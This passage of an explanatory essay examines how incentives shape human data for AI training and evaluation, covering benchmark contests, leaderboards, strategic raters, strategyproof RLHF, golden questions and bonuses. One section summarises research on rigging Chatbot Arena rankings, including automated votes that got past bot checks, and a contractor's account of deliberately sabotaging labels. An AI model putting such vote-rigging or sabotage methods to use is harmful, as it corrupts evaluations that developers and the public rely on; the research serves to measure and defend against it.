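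FrontierMath gives another reason to doubt that prizes were the main problem. Mathematicians wrote and vetted this set of extremely hard problems for the research group Epoch AI, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected errors in 42%. The writers may have had other incentives, but none was competing for HLE's prizes. When a problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, writers make mistakes and reviewers miss them, regardless of what they are paid.

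Prizes may still affect which mistakes people make. A contributor who wants to impress the judges has a reason to choose an obscure fact or a surprising twist, and these are harder to check than ordinary questions. Prizes could also attract careless entries. If these doubled the error rate among drafts, the final rate in the invented example would rise from 21% to 36%. Nobody has measured either effect in HLE. A collector could test for them by randomly offering some contributors a prize for difficulty and others a flat fee, then having experts solve every draft before giving it to any model. Another option is to pay for questions whose answers other experts can reproduce, as the science test GPQA did.

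Google DeepMind is now running a contest with a similar incentive. On 24 November 2026 it launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models can reliably answer simple questions. An accompanying three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The test's 544 questions had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail, a quality called "Shock Value" (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*).

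The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If models solved 97% of sound entries in the public contest and entrants mislabelled one entry in 200, about 14% of the entries that defeated the models would have wrong answer keys. But simple questions are much easier to check. Anyone can recount the coffee mugs in a picture without the rare expertise needed to check a disputed question about quasicategories.

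### Contests for training data

The same kind of filter can affect training directly when collectors pay for questions that stump the model. If the contributor's ideal answer is wrong and the collector uses it as a demonstration, the new model learns the mistake. If the collector uses it to grade the model during reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only when it makes the same mistake. No public audit shows how often this happens, but the arithmetic is the same as for HLE.

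Most contests for training data haven't required contributors to make a model fail. In 2023 the software company Databricks asked its more than 5,000 employees to write demonstrations that it could use commercially. It offered a prize to the top 20 contributors and published a leaderboard every night. The company had doubted that it would get 10,000 entries, but it received more than 15,000 within a week and then closed the contest because it worried about productivity. It published the results as databricks-dolly-15k.

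A leaderboard creates different incentives from piece pay. An employee in 2,000th place gains almost nothing from another entry, but someone in 21st place may gain a prize, so the pressure to write quickly is strongest for people who already contribute a lot. If the ranking depends mainly on volume, their haste affects a large share of the data. Databricks told employees not to use generative AI or copy from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain tasks. It also warned users that the data might contain typos and errors from Wikipedia, and might reflect the interests of its employees.

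In *AlpaGasus* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the Dolly entries and kept about 3,000, a fifth of the total. Models trained on those entries did better than models trained on all of them. This suggests that many entries added little or did harm, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard was responsible. Office workers writing demonstrations at a flat rate might have produced just as many weak ones. AI judges also did much of the evaluation, so the result partly reflects how those judges score answers.

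OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, relied on volunteers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 people wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers rated one another's messages, earned points and could see their place on a leaderboard. They couldn't make money by rushing, but someone who cared about rank could still gain points that way.

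The main weakness Köpf and colleagues describe is the narrow range of people who took part. Nearly 90% of the volunteers who answered a survey were men, with a median age of 26, and the most active users contributed far more than the rest. A model trained on this data will learn the habits of a fairly small group of enthusiasts. Their answers may still reflect their real judgment, but a leaderboard can widen the imbalance by encouraging the keenest contributors to do even more.

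### Experts on the record

The contests don't show what people would have submitted without an audience. The clearest evidence on that comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts of past meetings still existed, and the central bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that outsiders would read it.

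In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the two periods using software that sorts words into topics. They expected publicity to matter most to newer members, who still had a reputation to build, so they looked at how those members changed relative to experienced colleagues.

Each meeting had a discussion of the economy and then a debate about policy. The change led newer members to cover more topics and refer to more data when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. It also made them more conformist in the policy debate, where they engaged less with others' arguments and kept closer to the topics that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, talked about.

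Hansen, McMahon and Prat also estimated how much each member's words influenced what others discussed later. Newer members became more influential, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. Greater influence on discussion doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved. Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied the same change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings.

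Making experts' reasoning public when collecting AI training data might make the experts more thorough but less willing to disagree with their peers. A lawyer who knows that colleagues will read an explanation may look up more cases before writing it, but then avoid saying that a senior colleague's favourite answer is wrong. An audience therefore helps if the collector wants research notes, but may do harm if the collector wants an independent vote on which answer is better.

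Publicity can also make experts' forecasts diverge. In another example with invented numbers, 100 economists all expect growth of 2% next year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A newspaper will praise whoever comes closest. If they all report 2%, each has a 1% chance of being praised. If one of them reports 2.2% instead, they win whenever growth is above 2.1%, which happens about 46% of the time. Their forecast is hardly less accurate on average, but it no longer matches what they believe. The others have the same incentive, so their forecasts will spread out.

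Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, developed a model of this kind and compared it with 20 years of forecasts of US growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster's, but many forecasters kept departing from it by a wide margin. The departures tended to be larger in the parts of the industry where forecasters had more to gain from publicity. This pattern supports the model but doesn't prove it, because bold forecasters may prefer jobs that bring publicity.

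Reputation seems to make people bolder or more cautious depending on what happens to those who are wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after inaccurate or unusual forecasts. Lamont (2002) found that economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established.

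None of these people was producing data for AI, but collectors of such data create both kinds of incentive. An agreement test that removes raters who differ from the majority puts them in a position like the young analyst's. A prize for the 50 best questions works like the newspaper's praise for the closest forecast. A junior lawyer and a famous professor working for the same collector could distort their answers in opposite directions, and a collector who averaged those answers would see only that experts disagree.

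## Raters who want to steer or spoil the model

Some raters care what the model learns, while those who fear dismissal or hope for a prize may not. A rater who likes short answers might always vote for the shorter one, even when they think the longer one is slightly better. A rater who resents AI might pick the worse answer on purpose. The collector can still learn from the first rater's votes, because they exaggerate a real preference, but the saboteur's votes favour answers the rater thinks are worse.

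### Pulling an average

Five raters want a chatbot's formality set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they all report honestly and the collector takes the mean, the setting is 4. The rater who wants 6 can get it by reporting 16, because (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 16) / 5 = 6. If the collector takes the median, the middle report, the setting stays at 4.

Under the median, that rater gains nothing by lying. Any report above 4 leaves the setting where it is, and any report below 4 moves it further from 6. Economists trace the general result to Hervé Moulin's work around 1980. It holds when each person has one favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it.

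Limiting the scale weakens exaggeration but doesn't remove it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same rater can raise the mean only to 4.8. If the others exaggerate in response, the reports can settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The exaggerations happen to cancel, returning the mean to 4, but the collector sees two opposed camps instead of five people with fairly similar tastes.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far away the minority is. If three raters want 3 and two want 10, the median is 3 and the mean is 5.8. The median also limits sabotage but doesn't prevent it. If the rater who wants 2 reports 16 out of spite, the median moves from 4 to 5 and the mean rises to 6.8.

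### Exaggerating with a choice of two answers

A rater who can only pick A or B can't exaggerate by reporting a number such as 16, but can still choose more consistently than their real preference justifies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who prefers short answers by 0.5 picks the short one 62% of the time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that when a developer trains on everyone's pooled votes, such a rater gains by appearing more decisive. The rater does best by picking the short answer every time.

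If honest raters already pick their preferred answer every time, they cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Pooled training is then strategyproof, meaning no contributor can gain by misreporting. This result assumes that the finished model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did and picks each answer about as often as they did. In effect, the model gives the answer that a randomly chosen rater would pick.

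Raters have another reason to misreport their preferences when a developer trains the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, describes pooled preference learning as an implicit Borda count, an election method that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters prefer plain answers to formal ones, two prefer formal to plain, and all five like slang least. Plain answers get 8 points, formal answers 7 and slang none. If the two who prefer formal answers choose slang over plain in ordinary two-answer comparisons, plain drops to 6, slang gets 2 and formal wins with 7.

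### Why existing methods reward misreporting

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine whether a training method could remove raters' incentive to misrepresent their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by misrepresenting their preferences than by labelling honestly, whatever the other raters submit. The definition uses expected results because even honest labels involve some randomness.

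Their simplest counterexample has two raters and two possible chatbots. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Chatbot A scores 0.5 on both, while chatbot B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises total reward picks A, whose total is 1 against B's 0.75. Now the brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Their reported reward from A falls to zero, so the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The method picks B, and the liar's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the other rater's falls to zero. In a similar example, the same lie works against a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

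A single strategic rater can also wipe out almost all of the total reward. In the example that proves this, everyone except one rater benefits greatly from behaviour A. The remaining rater gains a tiny amount from behaviour B, which also has a prominent feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to love that feature, the rater gets the method to choose B. The example is deliberately extreme because the strongest preference that one rater can report slightly outweighs the real preferences of all the others combined. This is unlikely on a large project where everyone labels a similar number of pairs.

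### The cost of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that removing the incentive completely can greatly reduce the total reward raters get from the model. With k raters, any strategyproof method may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the total reward that the best policy (way for the model to behave) would give them.

The proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule can elect at least three candidates and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

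Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning an election into a training problem, in which each candidate becomes a possible behaviour. A rater's reward is 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost zero for everything else. Any strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow a single rater or always choose from at most two behaviours.

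Suppose a method always picks the favourite behaviour of the first of five raters. That rater likes X most and Y second, while the other four like Y most and X least. The method picks X, for a total reward of about 1, although Y would have given almost 5. A method limited to two behaviours can do even worse, because all five raters may prefer a behaviour it can't pick.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Whichever rater is chosen, the method picks a behaviour with a total reward of about 1 and misses the compromise, which has a total reward of almost 5. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the method would guarantee no more than a fortieth of the best total reward.

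Those preferences are unusual, and real ones may cause much smaller losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, then calculated how well a random dictatorship would serve them. In theory its losses have no limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. The four datasets didn't show that pattern, and the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, so the finding isn't limited to tiny panels, though it depends on describing their preferences with 15 features.

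### Taking a median of preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's preferences separately, as a weight on each feature of an answer.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
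3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

The pessimistic last step keeps the method from relying on a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

This avoids the 1/k result by assuming the collector can adjust every feature independently. If a chatbot can become warmer without becoming longer, the best policy depends only on whether the median rater wants more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more warmth can't do better than to say so, for the same reason that reporting 16 doesn't move the median formality. The earlier choice between two chatbots violates this assumption, because the briefer one has no warmth. Real chatbots probably violate it often, since extra detail usually makes an answer longer.

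With unlimited data, honesty is each rater's best strategy under these assumptions. With limited data, estimation errors can change a median's sign, so a small incentive to lie remains. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover every behaviour that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for this kind of training need them to cover only the best one.

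The loss in quality has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k × √(d/n). More raters reduce the first part but increase the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing. The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as raters join, which wouldn't happen if their preferences were as lopsided as the 3s and 10s in the formality example.

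The method needs raters' identities and enough labels from each person to estimate their tastes. It also assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a large simplification for judgments about language. Strategyproofness does not prevent sabotage, because a rater who wants a bad model can report a preference for bad answers.

### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge people for its effect on others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups such as hospitals or company departments that share one customised model. Each group reports its size and preferences. The provider trains the model that maximises total reported benefit, then charges each group for whatever the others lose because it took part.

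With this charge in the brevity and warmth example, the brevity rater pays nothing when both raters are honest, because the method picks A, which the warmth rater would also have chosen alone. The brevity rater keeps a benefit of 0.5. When the brevity rater lies, the warmth rater loses 0.5 and the brevity rater pays that amount. The net benefit from lying is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, half the benefit from being honest.

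Sun and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 models and two simulated groups, such as one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. Without charges, a group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. When the groups were charged, honest reports gave the best result in every case they tried. The groups were reward models, so the experiment tests whether honesty is the best strategy under the charges, not how people would respond to them.

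Calculating the exact charge requires an additional training run for each group, to find out what the provider would have built without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by stopping those runs early or reusing models saved during training, but both methods give up part of the guarantee. The scheme also suits customers better than contributors. A lawyer who earns $10 per comparison has no reason to pay for influence over a model they may never use.

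### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, raters report the probability that one answer is better than the other. The system later learns which answer customers actually preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

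Here α controls how quickly errors reduce a rater's influence. A rater who thinks A has a 70% chance of being better, and says so, has an expected squared error of 0.21. Claiming certainty to gain influence raises the expected error to 0.30. If α is 0.5 and each round has one such comparison, the honest rater's expected weight after 20 rounds is nearly three times the exaggerator's.

Hao and Duan prove that raters who want as much weight as possible do best by reporting honestly, and that the system's average performance approaches that of the most accurate rater. A simple average's performance does not, because it keeps giving poor raters the same weight. The median also fails in their model, because raters want the system to select their own report and so converge on some common number. Their simulation used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so it provides little evidence about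 how people behave.

The bigger limitation is the need for a later outcome that shows who was right. In a follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider questions that road sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road was congested. They note that generic crowd work lacks this kind of check. They accept that the median can make people honest, but show that it still loses accuracy over time because it never gives full credit to the best rater.

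No sensor can measure which of two poems is more moving. A collector could use later customers' preferences instead, but that would reduce the influence of honest raters with minority tastes. The method also assumes that raters care how much weight their ratings get. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that raters who misreport strategically care about how the finished model behaves.

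### Evidence of deliberate bad labelling

The clearest evidence of sabotage in AI data work is one anonymous account. In the same article that reported dismissals for AI use, Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage training, and otherwise paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted this mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of output.

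The arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose 300 people label equal numbers of pairs, and honest raters pick the better answer 73% of the time. One person who always picks the worse answer reduces the gap between the two answers' learned reward scores from 1.00 to 0.99. About 32% of the raters would have to do the same before the reward model ranked the worse answer higher.

There is even less direct evidence of exaggeration. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and Mechanical Turk workers who lie to qualify for better-paid tasks, but neither example shows a paid rater steering a chatbot. The forecasters may exaggerate because they expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, and the workers wanted money rather than a different model.

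Exaggeration would also be hard to spot, because a rater who always picks the shorter answer may honestly have a strong preference for it. So the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that exaggeration is rare.

### Careless and hostile votes in chatbot rankings

Public rankings give some people a much stronger motive. Chatbot Arena lets anyone type a request and compare answers from two models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and they see the models' names only afterwards. The votes feed a widely cited leaderboard, so a developer could benefit commercially from a higher place. Researchers also use the votes to train reward models, so distorted votes can affect training as well as reputation.

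Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measured how easily bad votes could change chatbot rankings. They treated a public set of about 55,000 votes on 64 models as accurate, then replaced some of the votes with random ones. Replacing 10% of the votes moved two of the three models they examined by five places, one up and one down, and did not move the third. Replacing 1% moved only one model, by two places.

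Votes cast to promote a particular model had larger effects. When such votes made up 10% of the data, each of the three promoted models rose by at least four places. At 1%, two rose by two or three places and one fell by two. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, which probably made their positions easier to change. A change of five places can also reflect only a small change in score if many models have nearly equal scores.

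Hiding the models' names is only a partial defence, because Zhao and colleagues found that a developer could usually recognise its own model's answers. They also got 100 automated votes past the live site's bot checks, all of them ties to avoid promoting any model. This shows the attack was feasible in October 2024, but not that anyone had used it to climb the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that even votes on pairs that don't include the promoted model can help it, because the ranking calculates all the scores together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) didn't test hostile voting, but warns that telling developers when testing of their models begins, and under what aliases, may make manipulation easier.

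Nobody knows how many real votes are careless or hostile. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the careless share, and honest disagreement makes both kinds hard to detect. They asked four committed students to judge answers to open-ended requests, giving them unlimited time and letting them ask the researchers questions. The students' agreement was low and sometimes no better than chance. A site that removed voters for disagreeing would therefore lose many honest ones. Comparing each voter's overall ranking of models with other people's may work better, because people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers.

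### Whether one paid rater can steer a model

A paid rater has less opportunity to steer or spoil a model than a hostile developer does, and more to lose by trying. The company collecting the ratings knows who the raters are, can dismiss them and decides which pairs of responses they see. Raters also cannot check whether their votes changed the model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that how much one rater can shift a pooled model depends on their share of the labels. If every rater prefers short answers by 0.5 and one starts picking the short answer every time, the learned gap rises from 0.50 to 0.54 when that person supplies one label in 40. It rises to 0.66 when they supply one in 10. An ordinary rater on a large project would be risking their income for a change too small to notice, so steering is probably much rarer than rushing or trying to please a reviewer. Limiting how many labels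 each person supplies would further reduce the incentive to steer.

That reasoning is less reassuring when many raters share an aim. If 30% of raters always pick the short answer, the gap doubles to 1.02, even if they don't coordinate. They also don't all need to believe it will work. The contractor who spoke to Cox kept choosing bad answers despite doubting that they made much difference.

One person is most likely to have a large effect in a small expert project. If a single lawyer writes the rubric for questions about sick leave, the collector can't take a median because there are no other reports.

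## Hidden checks, repeated questions and bonuses

Collectors can catch raters who rush by hiding golden questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones, or by asking a rater the same question twice. They can base the rater's bonus on either check.

### What a bonus pays for

Economists analyse this arrangement with a principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent for work whose quality the principal can't fully observe. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to human data. The collector announces a base payment, a bonus and a test. The rater then decides how much effort to make, which the collector can't see. Afterwards the collector checks the rater's answers to n golden questions and pays the bonus if the score reaches the pass mark. A rater who cares only about average earnings weighs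 the expected bonus against the effort needed to earn it, as in the proofreading model of Ho, Suri and colleagues. The base payment is guaranteed here, so it gives the rater no reason to try harder.

The collector wants accurate data for as little money as possible. But it has to offer enough for the rater to take the job, and the rater will put in only as much effort as is in their own interest.

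Suppose there are 20 golden questions and the pass mark is 17. A rater who is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, and one who is right 75% of the time has a 23% chance. If passing earns a $20 bonus, the extra accuracy raises expected pay by about $12.80. The rater will make the extra effort only if they value the time and trouble it takes at less than $12.80.

The theoretical paper *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) shows that the smallest bonus that makes extra effort worthwhile is the cost of that effort divided by the resulting increase in the chance of passing. Suppose careful reading raises the employment lawyer's accuracy from 75% to 90% but adds six minutes to each comparison. A batch of 100 comparisons, 20 of them golden, then takes ten more hours. If the lawyer values an hour at $60 and careful reading raises the chance of passing by 0.642, the bonus has to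 be at least $600 / 0.642, or about $935, on a batch that pays $1,000. With 50 golden questions and a pass mark of 42, the minimum falls to about $705, but the collector then pays $10 each for 50 answers it already has.

Raters have no reason to try harder if reviewers approve everything, because careful and careless raters then do equally well. When reviewers correct mistakes, a bonus for a correct final answer also goes to careless raters whose errors the reviewers fixed. According to *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed*, a bonus for a first answer that survives review need be no larger than one for a correct final answer, provided reviewers correct at least half of the mistakes. However, it brings back the incentive to predict what the reviewer will accept.

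Bonuses are common in research. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that 47 of the 88 papers that described payments combined base pay with a bonus. Some researchers set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb. A more exact calculation requires the rater's cost of effort, which collectors rarely know. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which designs payments for people who check AI output, suggests estimating it from past work or a pilot. The paper also simulates raters who put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, and argues that its payments would still give them a reason to check. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, says that the effect of a bonus also depends on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are.

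Some bonuses also reward speed. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do office work, two people completed each task and earned points towards a daily bonus. Anyone whose work needed revision got 0. If neither person's did, the faster one could get 2 points and the slower one 1. Suppose two careful workers are equally fast and their work never needs revision, so each averages 1.5 points. If one of them started rushing and always finished first, that worker would average more than 1.5 points as long as less than 25% of their work needed revision.

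### Why raters settle near the pass mark

A real rater can choose any level of effort, not just 75% or 90% accuracy. Suppose 75% takes no effort and each further percentage point costs the rater 50 cents. The bonus is still $20 and the pass mark stays at 85%. The rater then does best by choosing these levels of accuracy:

| Golden questions | Accuracy the rater chooses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
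| 20 | 92% | 93% |
| 200 | 89% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 99% |

Luck affects the score less on a longer test, so a rater can aim closer to the pass mark and still expect to pass. Unless the collector raises the pass mark, making the test longer and more precise leads to less accurate work.

Liu and colleagues prove that this behaviour makes extra monitoring much less valuable. If the rater's effort didn't depend on the test, a careful rater's chance of failing would fall exponentially as n increased. When the collector instead has to set the test so that a strategic rater chooses the right level of effort, the chance of failure falls only in proportion to

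1 / √(n log n)

Ignoring constants, increasing the number of golden questions from 100 to 400 reduces a 5% failure rate to about 2.2%. If contributors' effort were fixed, the same increase would reduce it to below 0.001%.

These failures cost the collector money because most people dislike risk and want higher average pay for a job where bad luck might lose them the bonus. The collector's payoff therefore approaches what it could get by observing effort directly, but only at the same slow rate.

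The proof assumes an idealised rater who knows the pass mark and can adjust their accuracy smoothly. Still, its result is consistent with the proofreading experiment by Ho, Suri and colleagues, in which people who knew that finding five mistakes would earn the bonus found fewer mistakes than people with a vaguer target.

### Choosing golden questions

The theory gives two criteria for golden questions. Their answers should be highly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer might reflect disagreement rather than carelessness. They should also resemble the ordinary questions, since raters can sometimes recognise golden questions and try hard only on those. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred.

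Writing that many by hand is expensive, so they propose selecting them with an existing reward model. The collector keeps the pairs with the widest gaps between the two answers' scores, where the model's predictions of which answer people would prefer are most confident. The collector can also ask experts to remove any pairs that look doubtful.

To test this, the researchers compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six datasets. Among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its predictions matched the labels more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two of the datasets are weaker evidence of human agreement, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one, and the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer in the other.

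The expert check matters because even a few wrong answer keys can make a test unreliable. If two of the 20 golden questions had the wrong answer on file, the careful rater's chance of passing would fall from 87% to about 51%.

A reward model can also be confident for a bad reason. If it learned from lawyers who added citations to please a reviewer, it may be most confident about pairs in which one answer has far more citations. Golden questions chosen for the model's confidence would then pay new raters to favor citations, as the lawyers did to please the reviewer.

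### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues tried their method on Prolific. Each of 90 people compared nine pairs of answers, seven ordinary and two golden, and picked the safer answer in each. Half the raters saw golden questions that a reward model had predicted with more than 99.99% certainty. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them that this was an attention check and which response to select. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

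The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary questions:

| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The questions that looked ordinary separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones somewhat better, but the two gaps differ by only about four points. With 45 raters in each half and seven ordinary questions per rater, that difference could easily be due to chance.

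The experiment doesn't show whether a bonus improves anyone's work, because both halves could earn the same one. The bonus may have gone to people who would have been accurate anyway. A collector could test this by giving everyone the same hidden questions and randomly choosing who can earn a bonus for answering them correctly. The results also don't cover close comparisons, because the seven ordinary questions had fairly clear answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy.

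### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions test whether a rater is self-consistent, so they need no answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, compares this check with the usual practice of having an expert review a sample of the rater's work.

Their model describes a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. For the careless lawyer who chose at random in 40% of comparisons, η is 0.6. Careful raters also change their minds sometimes, with a probability of δ/2. The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is then

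P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If the collector compares the rater with an expert instead, the chance of agreement is

P(agree) = 1/2 + ηc/2

Here c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks A and q is the chance that the expert does. When opinion is nearly evenly split, c is close to zero, and even a very careful rater agrees with the expert only slightly more than half the time.

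The next table applies these formulas to one rater who is always careful and another who is careful 80% of the time. It assumes that the expert is as likely as other people to hold each opinion, and that a careful rater changes their mind 5% of the time. The last column shows roughly how many checks a collector who counts only matches needs to tell the two raters apart, with a 10% risk of error either way.

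| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 100,000 |
| Expert, opinion split 70–30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 6,300 |
| Expert, opinion split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 110 |
| Repeated question | 95.0% | 86.0% | 65 |

Real datasets mix clear pairs with close ones, and an expert may use more information than a count of matches, so Liu and colleagues calculated the best any reviewer could do, even one who knew exactly how opinion split on every pair. In three datasets with many close pairs, telling careful raters from less careful ones still took about 100 to 500 checks. In a fourth, where most preferences were clear, it took far fewer. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to review several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts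 to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Repeats are much cheaper. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the retitled version of their study of inconsistent raters, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that many will catch only severe carelessness. If a collector requires matching answers on 16 of 20 repeats, a rater who always tosses a coin will fail more than 99% of the time, but a rater who is careful 80% of the time will pass 86% of the time.

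Self-consistency does better in the comparison partly because careless people in the model choose at random. Repeated questions can expose erratic work, but they can't expose a rater who has a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer, or who consistently pursues a second goal. An expert who checks the law is more likely to notice either problem.

### Paying for every correct answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares a bonus for passing with proportional pay, in which the rater is paid for each check they pass. With proportional pay, the collector's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other scheme improves on that rate. Four times as many checks cut the shortfall to a quarter, whereas with a pass mark they cut it to slightly under half. Proportional pay also gives raters no threshold to settle near, because each extra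 percentage point of accuracy earns the same amount.

The ranking changes if raters can choose only between a few levels of effort, because a well-placed pass mark then separates those levels very effectively. It also depends on how raters feel about risk. If a rater doesn't mind risk, proportional pay achieves the ideal result with any number of checks, as long as the collector can set the base payment as low as necessary.

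That freedom may not exist in practice. If the collector pays $1 for each correct answer to 20 golden questions, a rater who goes from 75% to 90% accuracy earns only $3 more. To match the $12.80 incentive from the earlier bonus, the collector would have to pay about $4.28 per correct answer. A rater with 90% accuracy would then earn about $77 from the golden questions, and the collector would probably cut the base payment to afford it. A pass mark puts less money at stake and, as Liu and colleagues note, gives the collector firmer control over the quality that raters choose.

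### Ratings without a settled preference

Some people who fail a repeated question may have been paying attention but had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research that began with the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

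The researchers looked for something similar in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mainly because they couldn't think of a stable preference anyone might have about the content.

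They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. One rater scored a chatbot's reply 87 and then 54. The chatbot had declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. In four cases the rater seemed to have misread the task, and in the last the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

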